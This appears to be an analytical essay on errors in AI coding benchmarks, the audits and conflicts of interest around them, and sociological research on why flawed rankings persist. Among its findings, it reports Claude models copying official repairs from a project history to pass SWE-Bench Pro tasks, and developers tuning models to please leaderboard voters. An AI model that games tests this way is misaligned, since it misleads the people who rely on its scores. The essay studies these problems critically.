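Laboratories published scores from both tests after they knew about the flaws. Ganhotra quotes two footnotes from 2026. In April, OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro and noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks for memorization had flagged some of the problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. The table still showed the full score.

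The table below shows what OpenAI and Anthropic reported when they launched their main models.

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | not reported | 58.6%, with a note on memorization |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not reported | 64.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | not reported | not reported |
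| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | not reported | not reported |

Anthropic was still reporting Verified scores four months after OpenAI's audit. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the day after it retracted its support for Pro, and *GPT‑5.6* (2026) includes Pro in its table of coding results with no footnote on that row.

By the autumn, neither test appeared in the two companies' launch tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition of whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports results on a newer version of FrontierCode and on FrontierSWE. The footnotes now concern the new tests. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid creating too many test files. It says the instruction resembles one in its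 coding product and that it did not tune the wording for the test.

The known errors may not be why the companies dropped the old tests. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.0% and 95.5% on Verified, which left little room to measure further progress even if every task had been sound. The best FrontierCode score in Anthropic's November table is 49.1%, which leaves much more room. The best score on Pro was only about 80%, so the retraction is a more plausible reason why they dropped it. Even so, the two explanations are hard to separate, because laboratories look for harder tests whenever scores get high.

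### Every change of order creates a loser

Correcting a level error leaves the ranking unchanged, but correcting an order error always makes some system lose its place, because one system can move up only if another moves down. In the banking re-grade of τ²-bench, no answer that had passed was marked as failing, but some systems that had ranked above gemini-3-flash still fell behind it or tied with it.

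This makes it hard for a ranked company to correct a ranking. Rivals can dismiss a correction that helps the company as self-serving, and the company has little reason to look for errors that favor it. People with no stake in the result are easier to believe, but they may lack the resources for an audit. Liu needed only a few days and public records to audit HAL and τ²-bench. For OpenAI's audit of Pro, five experienced engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews, which few outsiders could pay for.

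In July 2026 technology bloggers accused OpenAI of treating the coding benchmark Pro as authoritative while its own model led and as faulty once it lost. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), whose title opens with the Chinese for "double standard", relays their complaints that OpenAI rejected the test just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it.

Grok's result is a weak explanation for why OpenAI discredited Pro, because OpenAI had already lost the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Claude Fable 5 was more than 20 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Pro at its release. OpenAI had also attached its warning about memorization to Pro in April. A better version of the charge is that OpenAI discredited Pro, which it had recommended, because its upcoming flagship model trailed Anthropic's by 15 points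 on the test. The timing fits, since the launch came a day later, but OpenAI also printed the unfavourable comparison in its launch table, when it could easily have left it out.

The retraction would help OpenAI more if the broken tasks explained Claude's lead. In OpenAI's launch table, Fable 5 scores 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6%. If the two models were equally good on the sound tasks, Fable 5's whole lead of 15.4 points would have to come from the broken ones. If those make up 27.4% to 34.1% of the test, Fable 5's pass rate on them would have to be 45 to 56 percentage points higher than Sol's. Such a gap is possible if only one model has seen the solutions, but is unlikely if the tests are merely too strict or too vague. OpenAI's audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the scores on Pro but doesn't show that Sol deserved a higher place.

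An auditor's choice of tasks can also favour one side without any bad faith. OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to audit by looking at the failures of its own model, o3. The audit was therefore most likely to find tests that wrongly rejected o3's answers, while tests that hurt only other companies' models were likely to remain among the 362 unaudited tasks. For that reason alone, deleting the 82 faulty tasks and recalculating the scores would probably have improved o3's position. OpenAI avoided this problem by abandoning the whole benchmark instead of publishing a corrected ranking.

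### A competitor's audit and a referee's swap

Datacurve had a more direct interest in the result than OpenAI, because its audit of Pro was part of its case for DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each test and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An AI model then judged whether each repair worked. VentureBeat reported that Pro's graders rejected working repairs 24% of the time and accepted faulty ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. VentureBeat also reported an overall error rate of 32% for Pro, which makes sense only if both of Pro's figures are shares of all attempts.

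Datacurve's results call for caution because the judge was an AI model, it reviewed only about 90 attempts per model on each test, and the company's own product came out almost perfect. But Datacurve chose the tasks at random and published its test, all the attempts and the software for running them. OpenAI's engineers later used a different method and also found that about a third of Pro was faulty. The two figures measure different things, since Datacurve counted attempts and OpenAI counted tasks, but both audits found many tests that reject correct work. Their agreement is weaker evidence because OpenAI also benefited. When DeepSWE launched, GPT-5.5 led the best Claude model on it by 16 points.

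Datacurve's most damaging finding was that some models copied the official repair. The files that Pro gives a model include the project's full history, which contains that repair. In more than 12% of the reviewed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the model looked up the repair and pasted it in. These attempts made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was around 1% for Google's Gemini models, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Such uneven copying can cause an order error, but it is uncertain how many leaderboard places it changed, because the Claude models might have solved some of those tasks without the official repair.

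Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own in the rankings, gave this kind of copying as its reason for replacing Pro with DeepSWE in June. With the change, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, The Decoder reported. It passed Anthropic's agent Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, and came within a point of Claude Code with Fable 5. Codex had scored 31 on the index's selection of Pro tasks. If the index weighted its three tests equally, as its current version does, the 11-point rise means that Codex scored 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on Pro.

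Correcting an error cannot explain all of that rise, because DeepSWE also sets a different kind of work. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in Pro, and its instructions are less than half as long. Pro's instructions also tell the model not to modify any tests, and the models that Datacurve studied rarely wrote their own tests on Pro but did so in most attempts on DeepSWE. A model could reasonably rank higher on one benchmark than on the other even if both had perfect graders. Artificial Analysis could have isolated the effect of copying by deleting the project history and running Pro again. Epoch AI already deletes the later history when it runs SWE-bench Verified, to prevent copying.

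The swap also helped OpenAI's publicity. Its launch page for GPT-5.6 announced a record on the revised index, 2.8 points ahead of Fable 5. That does not make the decision biased. Artificial Analysis also replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October, and its index of coding agents had eight versions between May and November 2026. Frequent replacement keeps known errors from staying in the index for long, but it prevents readers from comparing a score from June with one from November, and it doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Cognition, which supplies FrontierCode, makes the coding agent Devin, which Artificial Analysis includes in its comparisons of agents.

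### Evidence that outsiders can check

An auditor's findings can be right even if the auditor has a motive. Anyone with Pro's files can check whether they contain the official repairs, regardless of what Datacurve sells. They can also check the test that imports get_annotation. Admissions that hurt the company making them are more credible than accusations against a rival. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 showed signs of having seen the answers to Verified, and Anthropic used a footnote to question some of the tasks behind its own scores.

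General estimates such as "about 30% broken" are harder to check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on Verified and Pro but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, other engineers could look for mistakes in the audit. Anyone who also had the models' results on each task could recalculate the scores without the broken tasks and see whether Fable 5 still leads GPT-5.6 Sol. Ganhotra would make records of this kind a condition for publishing any leaderboard.

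Some safeguards have to be in place before an audit starts. An auditor who draws tasks at random, as Datacurve did, cannot pick the ones that hurt a particular company. Reviewers cannot favour a model if they don't know which one wrote the answers they are judging. An auditor who commits in advance to publishing the new ranking, whoever gains, cannot favour one either. OpenAI's engineers came close to blind review on Pro, since they had to judge each task from its description, its tests and the official repair before seeing the analysis of models' attempts.

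All these checks are harder when a test is private. FrontierCode's tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them, and OpenAI has called for more privately written tests for that reason. But outsiders cannot search a private test for errors such as a misplaced space or an unfair function name, so they depend on its owner to find and admit them.

Openness can expose an auditor's mistakes too. Liu published the HAL audit's scripts with the first results in September. The rule for deciding whether the grader had run was too simple and missed 73 of the Generalist's conversations. Liu posted a correction in the same public discussion on 2 November and replaced the earlier figures.

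## How being ranked changes behaviour, and why people use rankings they distrust

Law school deans in the United States organised much of their work around a magazine ranking of their schools, even though they could explain its flaws at length. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying why. Their answer is relevant to AI leaderboards because the deans already knew about the errors, so publicising them further would not have helped.

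### The law school study

U.S. News & World Report began ranking colleges in 1983 and later added law schools. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), a published conversation, Espeland recalls deciding to study law schools after a former dean described how strongly the ranking affected them. The law school ranking was still new enough that long-serving staff could compare their work before and after it.

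Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. Some law schools refused to take part because they worried about the effects of being studied, and the study had no comparison group of unranked schools. It is therefore better at showing how the ranking entered into decisions than at measuring how much difference it made.

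Their 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, organises the findings around reactivity, the change in behaviour caused by being measured or ranked. They trace it to two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If applicants believe that one of two equally good schools is better, the stronger applicants go there, and it becomes the better school.

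The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one number so that people can compare them. Law schools have different purposes, and some exist mainly to train lawyers for public service, but U.S. News applied one formula to all of them. Qualities outside the formula stopped counting. Each school also received an exact rank, so it could improve and still fall if others improved more.

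*What's Observed in a Rating?*, by the sociologists Esposito and Stark (2019), describes a British ranking of prisons that combined escapes, education, management of resources and the time staff took to answer the telephone into a single figure. A good education programme may make escapes harder to prevent, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether a prison has put education or security first. Similarly, a buyer who sees only the average score in a composite index of AI models cannot tell a model that is good at coding from one that is good at reading documents.

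Espeland and Sauder found that rankings changed law schools' budgets, jobs and goals. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and into brochures for the academics who would rate them in the magazine's reputation survey. Career office staff spent time tracking down graduates to record whether they had work, which left less time for advising students. Some administrators knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over low numbers, and people who were good at managing numbers began to fill such posts. Universities hiring a dean asked candidates, directly or indirectly, what they would do about the ranking. Admissions staff who had looked for promising lawyers came under pressure to look for applicants who would raise the school's median test score.

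Some of these responses are gaming, which means raising a score without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure. Others are ordinary management decisions that pursue a doubtful goal. For example, a scholarship for a student with a high test score helps that student, even if the school would otherwise have given the money to someone poorer.

### One small fall in rank

Suppose a law school slips from 48th to 52nd only because a few rivals have started to count their graduates' jobs more generously. Some applicants with high test scores were undecided between this school and one that has just passed it, and a few more of them now choose the other. The school's median test score drops slightly. At the time of the study, that median counted for about an eighth of the U.S. News score. The dean can protect it by admitting fewer students, which reduces tuition income, or by offering bigger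 scholarships, which takes money from something else.

Some employers also use rank to decide where to recruit. If fewer of them visit a school, fewer of its graduates may find work quickly, which could lower its next score because employment counted towards it too. Surveys asking academics, lawyers and judges to rate schools' reputations made up 40% of the score, the largest component. Few respondents can know much about more than a handful of schools, and Espeland and Sauder argue that they rely on their memory of earlier rankings, so a school's past rank affects its current one.

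How long a mistake lasts depends on how much of it carries over. Take two equally good schools, and suppose that a reporting error gives one of them a lead of 4 points. If a share f of each year's lead returns the next year through applicants, employers and the survey, then the lead after n years is

4 × fⁿ.

After three years, the lead is down to half a point if f is 0.5, but is still 2.9 points if f is 0.9. Correcting the faulty figure in the second year would stop the error from recurring but would not bring back applicants who had already enrolled elsewhere. Re-grading an AI benchmark is simpler in this respect because the stored answers do not change while the wrong score is displayed.

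Neither interviews nor the stability of published rankings can determine the value of f. Esposito and Stark cite a count showing that 47 universities appeared in the U.S. News top 50 every year from 1999 to 2006, and that Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale never left the top five. A strong feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would real and lasting differences between universities. Esposito and Stark also mention a third possible explanation, which is that people treat the top institutions as the standard when deciding what a ranking should measure, so the same names stay there even after the criteria change.

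### Why a school could not ignore its rank

Organisations often satisfy outside demands on paper without changing how they work. A school can prepare documents for an inspection every few years and leave its teaching unchanged. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had not managed to limit the influence of the U.S. News ranking in the same way.

Sauder and Espeland took the idea of discipline from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a form of control in which people who know that others may be watching start to police themselves. A ranking puts every school under constant public observation. It also sets a common standard, so a school with an unusual purpose looks like it is falling short. Sauder and Espeland argue that administrators then absorb this standard. They worry about falling, and some are drawn in by the prospect of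 changing their school's rank themselves. Even deans who resist the ranking absorb its standard, because they have to study and discuss the formula to attack it.

A dean who ignores a ranking because its method seems worthless still loses applicants when the school falls in it. Schools that do respond may move up, pushing the dean's school further down. Each dean can therefore have good reason to comply with a ranking that all of them would prefer to get rid of.

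Espeland says the early resistance failed because deans do not control who applies to law school or where applicants go. Individual applicants had little power, but their combined choices fed into the next ranking, and the deans had to go along. This helps explain how a measure can stay in use after its errors are published. The people who understood the errors best were not the ones whose choices made the ranking influential. Evidence of a flaw would have eased the pressure on deans only if it had changed what applicants did.

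When Ossandón asked what a dean should do, Sauder suggested teaching students, donors and staff that a one-place change in rank means nothing, though a change of ten places may mean something. He added that if they were not persuaded, the dean would have the same problem as before. The advice would also suit readers of AI leaderboards, where neighbouring models are often only a couple of tasks apart.

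The sense of being trapped may also fade. Many of the deans in the study remembered their profession before the ranking. Sauder suspects that their successors, who have never known it without the ranking, question the ranking less, though he treats this as an open question. Espeland expects that most administrators still think the measures are poor and resent the time they spend producing data for them.

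University leaders elsewhere describe something similar. *The university ranking game in East Asia* draws on interviews at elite institutions in mainland China, South Korea and Japan. The interviewees did not believe in university rankings but engaged with them anyway. The researchers found that "ranking fever" had given way to fatigue, even in China and South Korea, whose universities have done well in the rankings.

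### Looking where others look

Espeland and Sauder explain why those being ranked comply, but say less about why readers keep consulting a ranking they distrust. Esposito and Stark concentrate on that question. They accept the usual complaints that rankings are simplistic, opaque, bad at prediction and subjective, but argue that accuracy is not what makes a ranking useful.

They rely on the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between first-order observation, which is looking at a thing, and second-order observation, which is looking at how other people see it. Many decisions depend on the second kind. A host choosing wine for a dinner with colleagues wants a bottle that will impress them, and a parent choosing a school wants one that employers will later think well of. Neither can know what those people think, but both can be fairly sure that they have seen the well-known ranking.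 The host and the parent can therefore use it as a guide to what others have in mind without trusting its assessment of the wine or the school.

A manager choosing an AI model for an office could reason in the same way. Suppose the manager has read that a leaderboard's answer key is faulty and suspects that the second-ranked model is slightly better than the first. If the gap is small, the office loses little by using the first. Picking the second means explaining the choice to a director who has seen only the table, so the manager may pick the first despite distrusting the ranking.

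On this view, a ranking's survival depends on its audience. Esposito and Stark illustrate this with the sociologist Lucien Karpik's history of the Michelin guide. In 1900 the guide was a practical handbook for motorists, with lists of repair shops, doctors and hotels that anyone could verify. From 1933 it graded restaurants, which is a matter of judgement, and its success grew. Karpik attributes this to a public of well-informed diners that was forming in France at the same time and used the guide to learn what people like themselves thought. Esposito and Stark say other ratings fail because they never attract such a public, so their judgements look like one stranger's opinions.

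The two explanations overlap, but they imply different effects from publishing an error. If applicants follow a ranking because they think it is roughly right, convincing evidence against it should lead some of them to stop using it. If they follow it because employers do, the evidence should matter only once they expect employers to hear of it and care. In that case, an announcement by a prominent user could have more effect than a better audit by someone unknown. SWE-Bench Pro fits the second explanation fairly well, since it disappeared from the main launch tables only after OpenAI had publicly withdrawn its support. But the evidence against Pro had also become stronger by then, so either explanation could account for the change.

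Esposito and Stark's essay has weaknesses as an explanation of why flawed rankings persist. They interpret other people's case studies and do not test a prediction. Their argument also comes close to being circular, because they define a ranking's success as people using it as a reference and then explain its success by that same use. They do not ask whether rankings help anyone decide well, and they go too far in treating accuracy as irrelevant. A ranking that put AlexNet, a model from 2012, above every current image classifier would soon lose its audience. Readers probably tolerate errors only while the order still looks plausible, and most of the known errors in AI benchmarks are too small to make it look implausible.

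Their view of secrecy also fits AI poorly. They argue that ratings are more powerful when their workings are obscure, because disclosing how a rating works reminds people that its makers could have chosen differently. But SWE-bench became a standard while its tasks and tests were public online.

### How criticism can help a ranking

The sociologists Ringel, Brankovic and Werron (2020) argue in *The Organizational Engine of Rankings* that attacking a ranking can strengthen it, because a ranking becomes established as people talk about it, and praise, neutral reporting and criticism all contribute. A university president who denounces a league table in a newspaper tells readers that the table exists and that presidents take it seriously.

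The article repeats this claim from the group's earlier work without testing it. It is about the organisations that produce rankings. Almost all the rankings of American universities published between 1900 and 1980 appeared only once. The psychologist James Cattell, who made several early in the century, had to compile lists of eminent scientists, write to the people who would judge them, wait for replies and calculate the results. Modern rankings come from organisations with paid staff and a reason to continue. U.S. News was in financial trouble when it published its first college ranking, which practically saved the business.

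An organisation can also keep publishing a ranking that its inventor wants to end. The economist Johann Graf Lambsdorff created the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt experts and business people think they are. When he stopped working on it, he wanted to retire the index, but the campaign group Transparency International kept publishing it.

Ranking organisations have people whose job includes replying to critics. Ringel (2021), in *Challenging Valuations*, interviewed members of these organisations and found that they put a great deal of work into responding to criticism, because a ranking's credibility needs constant upkeep. Times Higher Education, which ranks universities worldwide, holds events where its staff meet critics and discuss improvements to the method. A Danish government agency responsible for grading academic journals gave the task to scholars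 in each field, so anyone who disliked a grade had to argue with colleagues instead of the agency.

*The discursive resilience of university rankings* (Ringel and Hamann, 2023) separates criticism of a ranking's harmful effects from criticism of its method. Pointing out a known error is criticism of the second kind. If a critic shows that a formula gives the wrong weight to class size, the publisher can change the weight in next year's edition, announce a better method and thank the critic. If a critic objects that the ranking makes universities neglect poorer students, there is no obvious change to the formula that would fix the problem.

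In a companion essay, *University rankings and their critics* (2023), Hamann and Ringel describe rankers and their critics as helping to sustain each other. They wrote it while leading American law and medical schools were pulling out of the U.S. News rankings, and they expected even these withdrawals to give rankers a chance to become more resilient.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete because interviews with the producers of established rankings leave out those whose rankings did not survive criticism. Ringel and colleagues mention, for example, that the makers of two early series on American graduate schools stopped presenting their findings in rank order in response to objections. Attention can help a ranking survive while its publisher has credible answers to critics, but it can also make more people aware that the publisher has none.

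Faults in the AI benchmark SWE-bench led to a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified, which kept the name and had OpenAI's endorsement, as the Bielefeld group would expect. Criticism of SWE-Bench Pro ended with OpenAI's retraction, and no corrected version followed to restore its standing. Whether a publisher is willing and able to repair a benchmark may matter more than how much the benchmark is criticised.

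### Distrust and use among eight computer scientists

There is little direct evidence about how people use AI leaderboards they distrust. The closest equivalent to the law school study is a much smaller one by Sadeghi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who interviewed eight people for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three study language processing, two study how people interact with computers, two work on systems and privacy, and one is in another field. The interviewer asked each about the last time they had chosen a model and about any time a leaderboard had affected a decision.

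The paper's headline finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards yet continued to use them as rough aids. But its tally of the interviews records scepticism in only six of the eight, and the use of a leaderboard to narrow down options in only three. One of the five who had known little or nothing about leaderboards said they had never checked a model ranking. At most a few of the participants, then, were using rankings they distrusted.

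Those few have an understandable reason to use rankings they distrust. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a first guess to revise after trying the models. Someone can reasonably think a leaderboard unreliable about which of two top models is better and still trust it to separate the top ten from the bottom fifty. This is first-order observation: they use the ranking, though imprecise, to learn about the models themselves, so explaining their behaviour doesn't require a theory about watching other people. It also fits the evidence that known errors tend to move models by a place or two rather than by thirty.

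The language researchers, who felt pressure to compare their work with top-ranked systems, were in a position closer to the deans'. All three said the pressure came from peer reviewers. One called the comparison a tradition, and another said the choice of models to compare came from the existing literature. A researcher in this position has to use the standard benchmark even after reading about its errors, because a paper without the usual comparison may be rejected. One participant said reviewers had asked why they hadn't used a larger model, although the university could not afford the computing power. None of the researchers in the other fields described such pressure. Those in systems and privacy said their fields judge work by things such as formal proofs of privacy.

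Most of the eight participants relied mainly on colleagues' advice, and one language researcher estimated that 90% of model choices came from recommendations. The participants trusted people they knew the most, independent testers less, and the companies selling the models the least. Several tried a new model only after others had adopted it. This supports Esposito and Stark's idea that people decide by watching each other, but counts against the importance they give to rankings. A public ranking is only one way to find out what others use, and people in a laboratory can also ask their colleagues.

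All eight participants preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks. Seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks, and five also mentioned that people could manipulate arena votes. But the interviewer showed each participant a visual guide to the two kinds of leaderboard, and some must have had almost no earlier experience of either. A preference they formed during the interview is weak evidence of what they do at work.

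Eight interviews can show that a researcher may consult a ranking despite distrusting it, and that reviewers' expectations can keep a benchmark in use among people who doubt it, but they can't show how common either is. Five of the eight participants knew little about leaderboards. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 91%, and this sample was not random. Sadeghi recruited participants through Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts, and conducted and coded all the interviews alone. Sadeghi also used leaderboards regularly, and acknowledges in the paper that this could have coloured the analysis. Participants were able to check a written summary of what they had said.

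### How well the law school comparison fits AI

The law school study describes one dominant ranking of institutions that last for decades, read by applicants who cannot try a school before enrolling. AI differs on all three points, and these differences mostly weaken the comparison.

*Strength in Numbers?* (2006) compared law schools, which U.S. News ranked without a serious rival, with business schools, which had several well-known rankings. Sauder and Espeland found that having several rankings weakened the influence of each, since a business school that did badly on one could point to another. AI companies are in a similar position to business schools, since they choose which results to print when they launch a model. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both left the SWE-bench tests out of their launch tables without any visible penalty, while law schools had no comparable way to leave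 the U.S. News ranking.

Having many rankings may not remove the bad ones, though. The deans had a shared reason to fight U.S. News, even if they lost. A company that does badly on a flawed AI benchmark can quote a different one instead of fighting it, while companies that do well on the flawed one keep quoting it. The pressure can also be strong within a small field even when it is weak across the industry. A language researcher whose reviewers all expect results on the same benchmark faces something much like a single dominant ranking.

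Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI launched three main models between April and September 2026. A law school keeps its name and history, so people who rate its reputation can draw on past ranks. But when a program scores a model by running hidden tests on its code, the previous model's rank doesn't affect the result. Voters on Arena compare two unnamed answers, so a model's position can't sway them unless they recognise its style. Last year's rank therefore has almost no direct effect on this year's score, so the part of f that comes from this direct effect is close to zero.

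A high rank may still lead to better models indirectly, because companies last longer than models. It can attract customers and investors, whose money buys computing power that helps the company train a better model later. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one Espeland and Sauder describe for law schools. Reports that Arena ranks influence funding make it plausible. Nobody has yet separated this effect from the simpler possibility that good models both rank highly and attract investors.

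When new models quickly replace old ones, an unfair score for one model soon stops mattering, because few people will be choosing that model a year later. But a fault in the benchmark itself, such as a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention, affects every new model tested on it. Fast turnover also means that a newly top-ranked system may have lost its place by the time people try it, since some of the Waterloo participants waited weeks or months to do so.

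The largest difference is that users can test AI models themselves. A researcher can give the same twenty problems to three models in an afternoon, whereas an applicant cannot spend a term at each of three law schools before choosing. Sadeghi and colleagues write that seven of their eight participants relied heavily on such hands-on testing, although in their tally only four selected models by trial and error. One participant described running every candidate model on the group's own examples and keeping whichever did best. Someone who does this depends much less on whether the public ranking is right.

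Apart from their cost, private tests are a limited remedy because people test only the models they have thought of. If they take their shortlist from a leaderboard where a broken grader has pushed a good model down to fortieth place, comparing the top five won't reveal the mistake. Several of the Waterloo participants stopped looking once they had a model that was good enough, and reused it in later projects.

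Testing also shows only which model works best for the person doing the test. A language researcher may know from experience that a benchmark ranks two systems in the wrong order, but reviewers will still want to see the benchmark score.

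## Gaming, and why it gives the ranked a stake in the flaw

The law school deans disliked a ranking that hurt them, but an AI company may benefit from a flawed test because it has learned to score well on it. Fixing the test would take away that advantage, so the company would have a reason to leave the flaw alone.

### Four ways to gain five points

Suppose four companies each gain five points on a coding benchmark. The first trained a model that repairs more bugs in any program, which is honest improvement. The second gathered public code for training and unknowingly included the benchmark's solutions, which is accidental contamination. The third moved engineers from translation to coding because buyers look at coding leaderboards. This is ordinary reactivity, because the model does code better, although people who need translations lose out. Only the fourth company is gaming the benchmark,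 because it deliberately trained its model on the solutions to raise its score without making the model better at repairing bugs.

Accidental contamination and gaming can have the same effect on a ranking, and outsiders can rarely prove intent. Intent still affects whether a flaw persists, because a company that deliberately exploited the flaw knows what it would lose from a fix.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines gaming more broadly, as any strategic action aimed at improving a model's place on a leaderboard, which could include training a better model. It analyzes how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest such set. This offers limited protection, because a developer can use any set that is small enough to train on.

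Other cases are borderline. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who choose training examples that closely resemble the test's without copying any of them. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores AI code-review tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions. The paper concedes that the most sophisticated way to game this score would be to make suggestions that programmers act on, and treats that as legitimate improvement. That is reasonable if programmers act on the suggestions that matter, but a tool that learned to propose only small, agreeable changes could score well and miss serious faults.

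### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to fail "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where stable relationships between the money supply and other quantities broke down when officials tried to use them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people quote in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency.

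In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a statistic to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school testing. Test scores can be a good guide to what pupils have learned while teachers aim at general competence, but once teachers aim at the scores, the scores become a worse guide and the teaching suffers.

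Goodhart's law is about a relationship between numbers, and it can hold without cheating or harm. Campbell's law says that the number is corrupted and the activity itself is damaged. For an AI benchmark, Goodhart's law predicts that scores will become a worse guide to ability. Campbell's law also predicts that the models will get worse, for example if a company trains a model to please voters at the expense of accuracy.

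Neither law predicts how fast this happens or whether it changes the ranking. Researchers tuned their models against ImageNet for about a decade, yet the ranking mostly held when Recht and colleagues tested the models on new images.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about gaming an AI leaderboard concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million battles (votes between two models' answers), covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site to find unreleased models, and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Models can answer wrongly, so the counts for each company are approximate.

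Arena let developers test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. They counted ten from Google and none from university laboratories. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

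Access to data was also uneven. Each battle gives a developer a real user's request, which it can use for training. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

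To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena, with another AI model as judge. With no Arena data, the model beat a rival from Meta 23.5% of the time. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7% of the time, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Whether this is gaming depends on how people read the ranking, because a model that answers Arena users better has not necessarily improved for anyone else.

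Arena had also removed many models from regular battles. Its code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a modest difference. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, while users' requests were changing, altered the final ranking. This shows that removals can cause ranking errors, but not that they did on Arena, because the researchers chose the simulation's win rates.

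Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely.

Meta's launch exposed a separate problem, because the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and promised to tighten its own rules. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

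### Arena's reply

Arena answered that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that the ArenaHard experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes. This does limit the result, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

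Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of its leaderboard, giving 40.9% instead. Most of this gap comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for models whose makers release everything needed to rebuild them and 29.7% for other downloadable models, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The main disagreement was about how much a developer gains by testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, reporting in one passage that ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation and in another that twenty raised it by about 50. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points and that the gain fades as new votes arrive.

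### The best of 27

A simple calculation gives a rough check on these numbers. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Their measured ratings will still differ, because different voters rate each variant on different requests. If these random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a developer that publishes only the highest of the 27 ratings will, on average, overstate the variants' true rating by 2.0σ through chance alone.

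The size of σ depends on the number of votes. Under Arena's rating formula, a model that has faced n evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings has a standard error of about 347/√n points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error (σ) | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

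The same method gives about 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's 11. So Arena was right that noise alone could not produce gains of 50 or 100 points under its rules.

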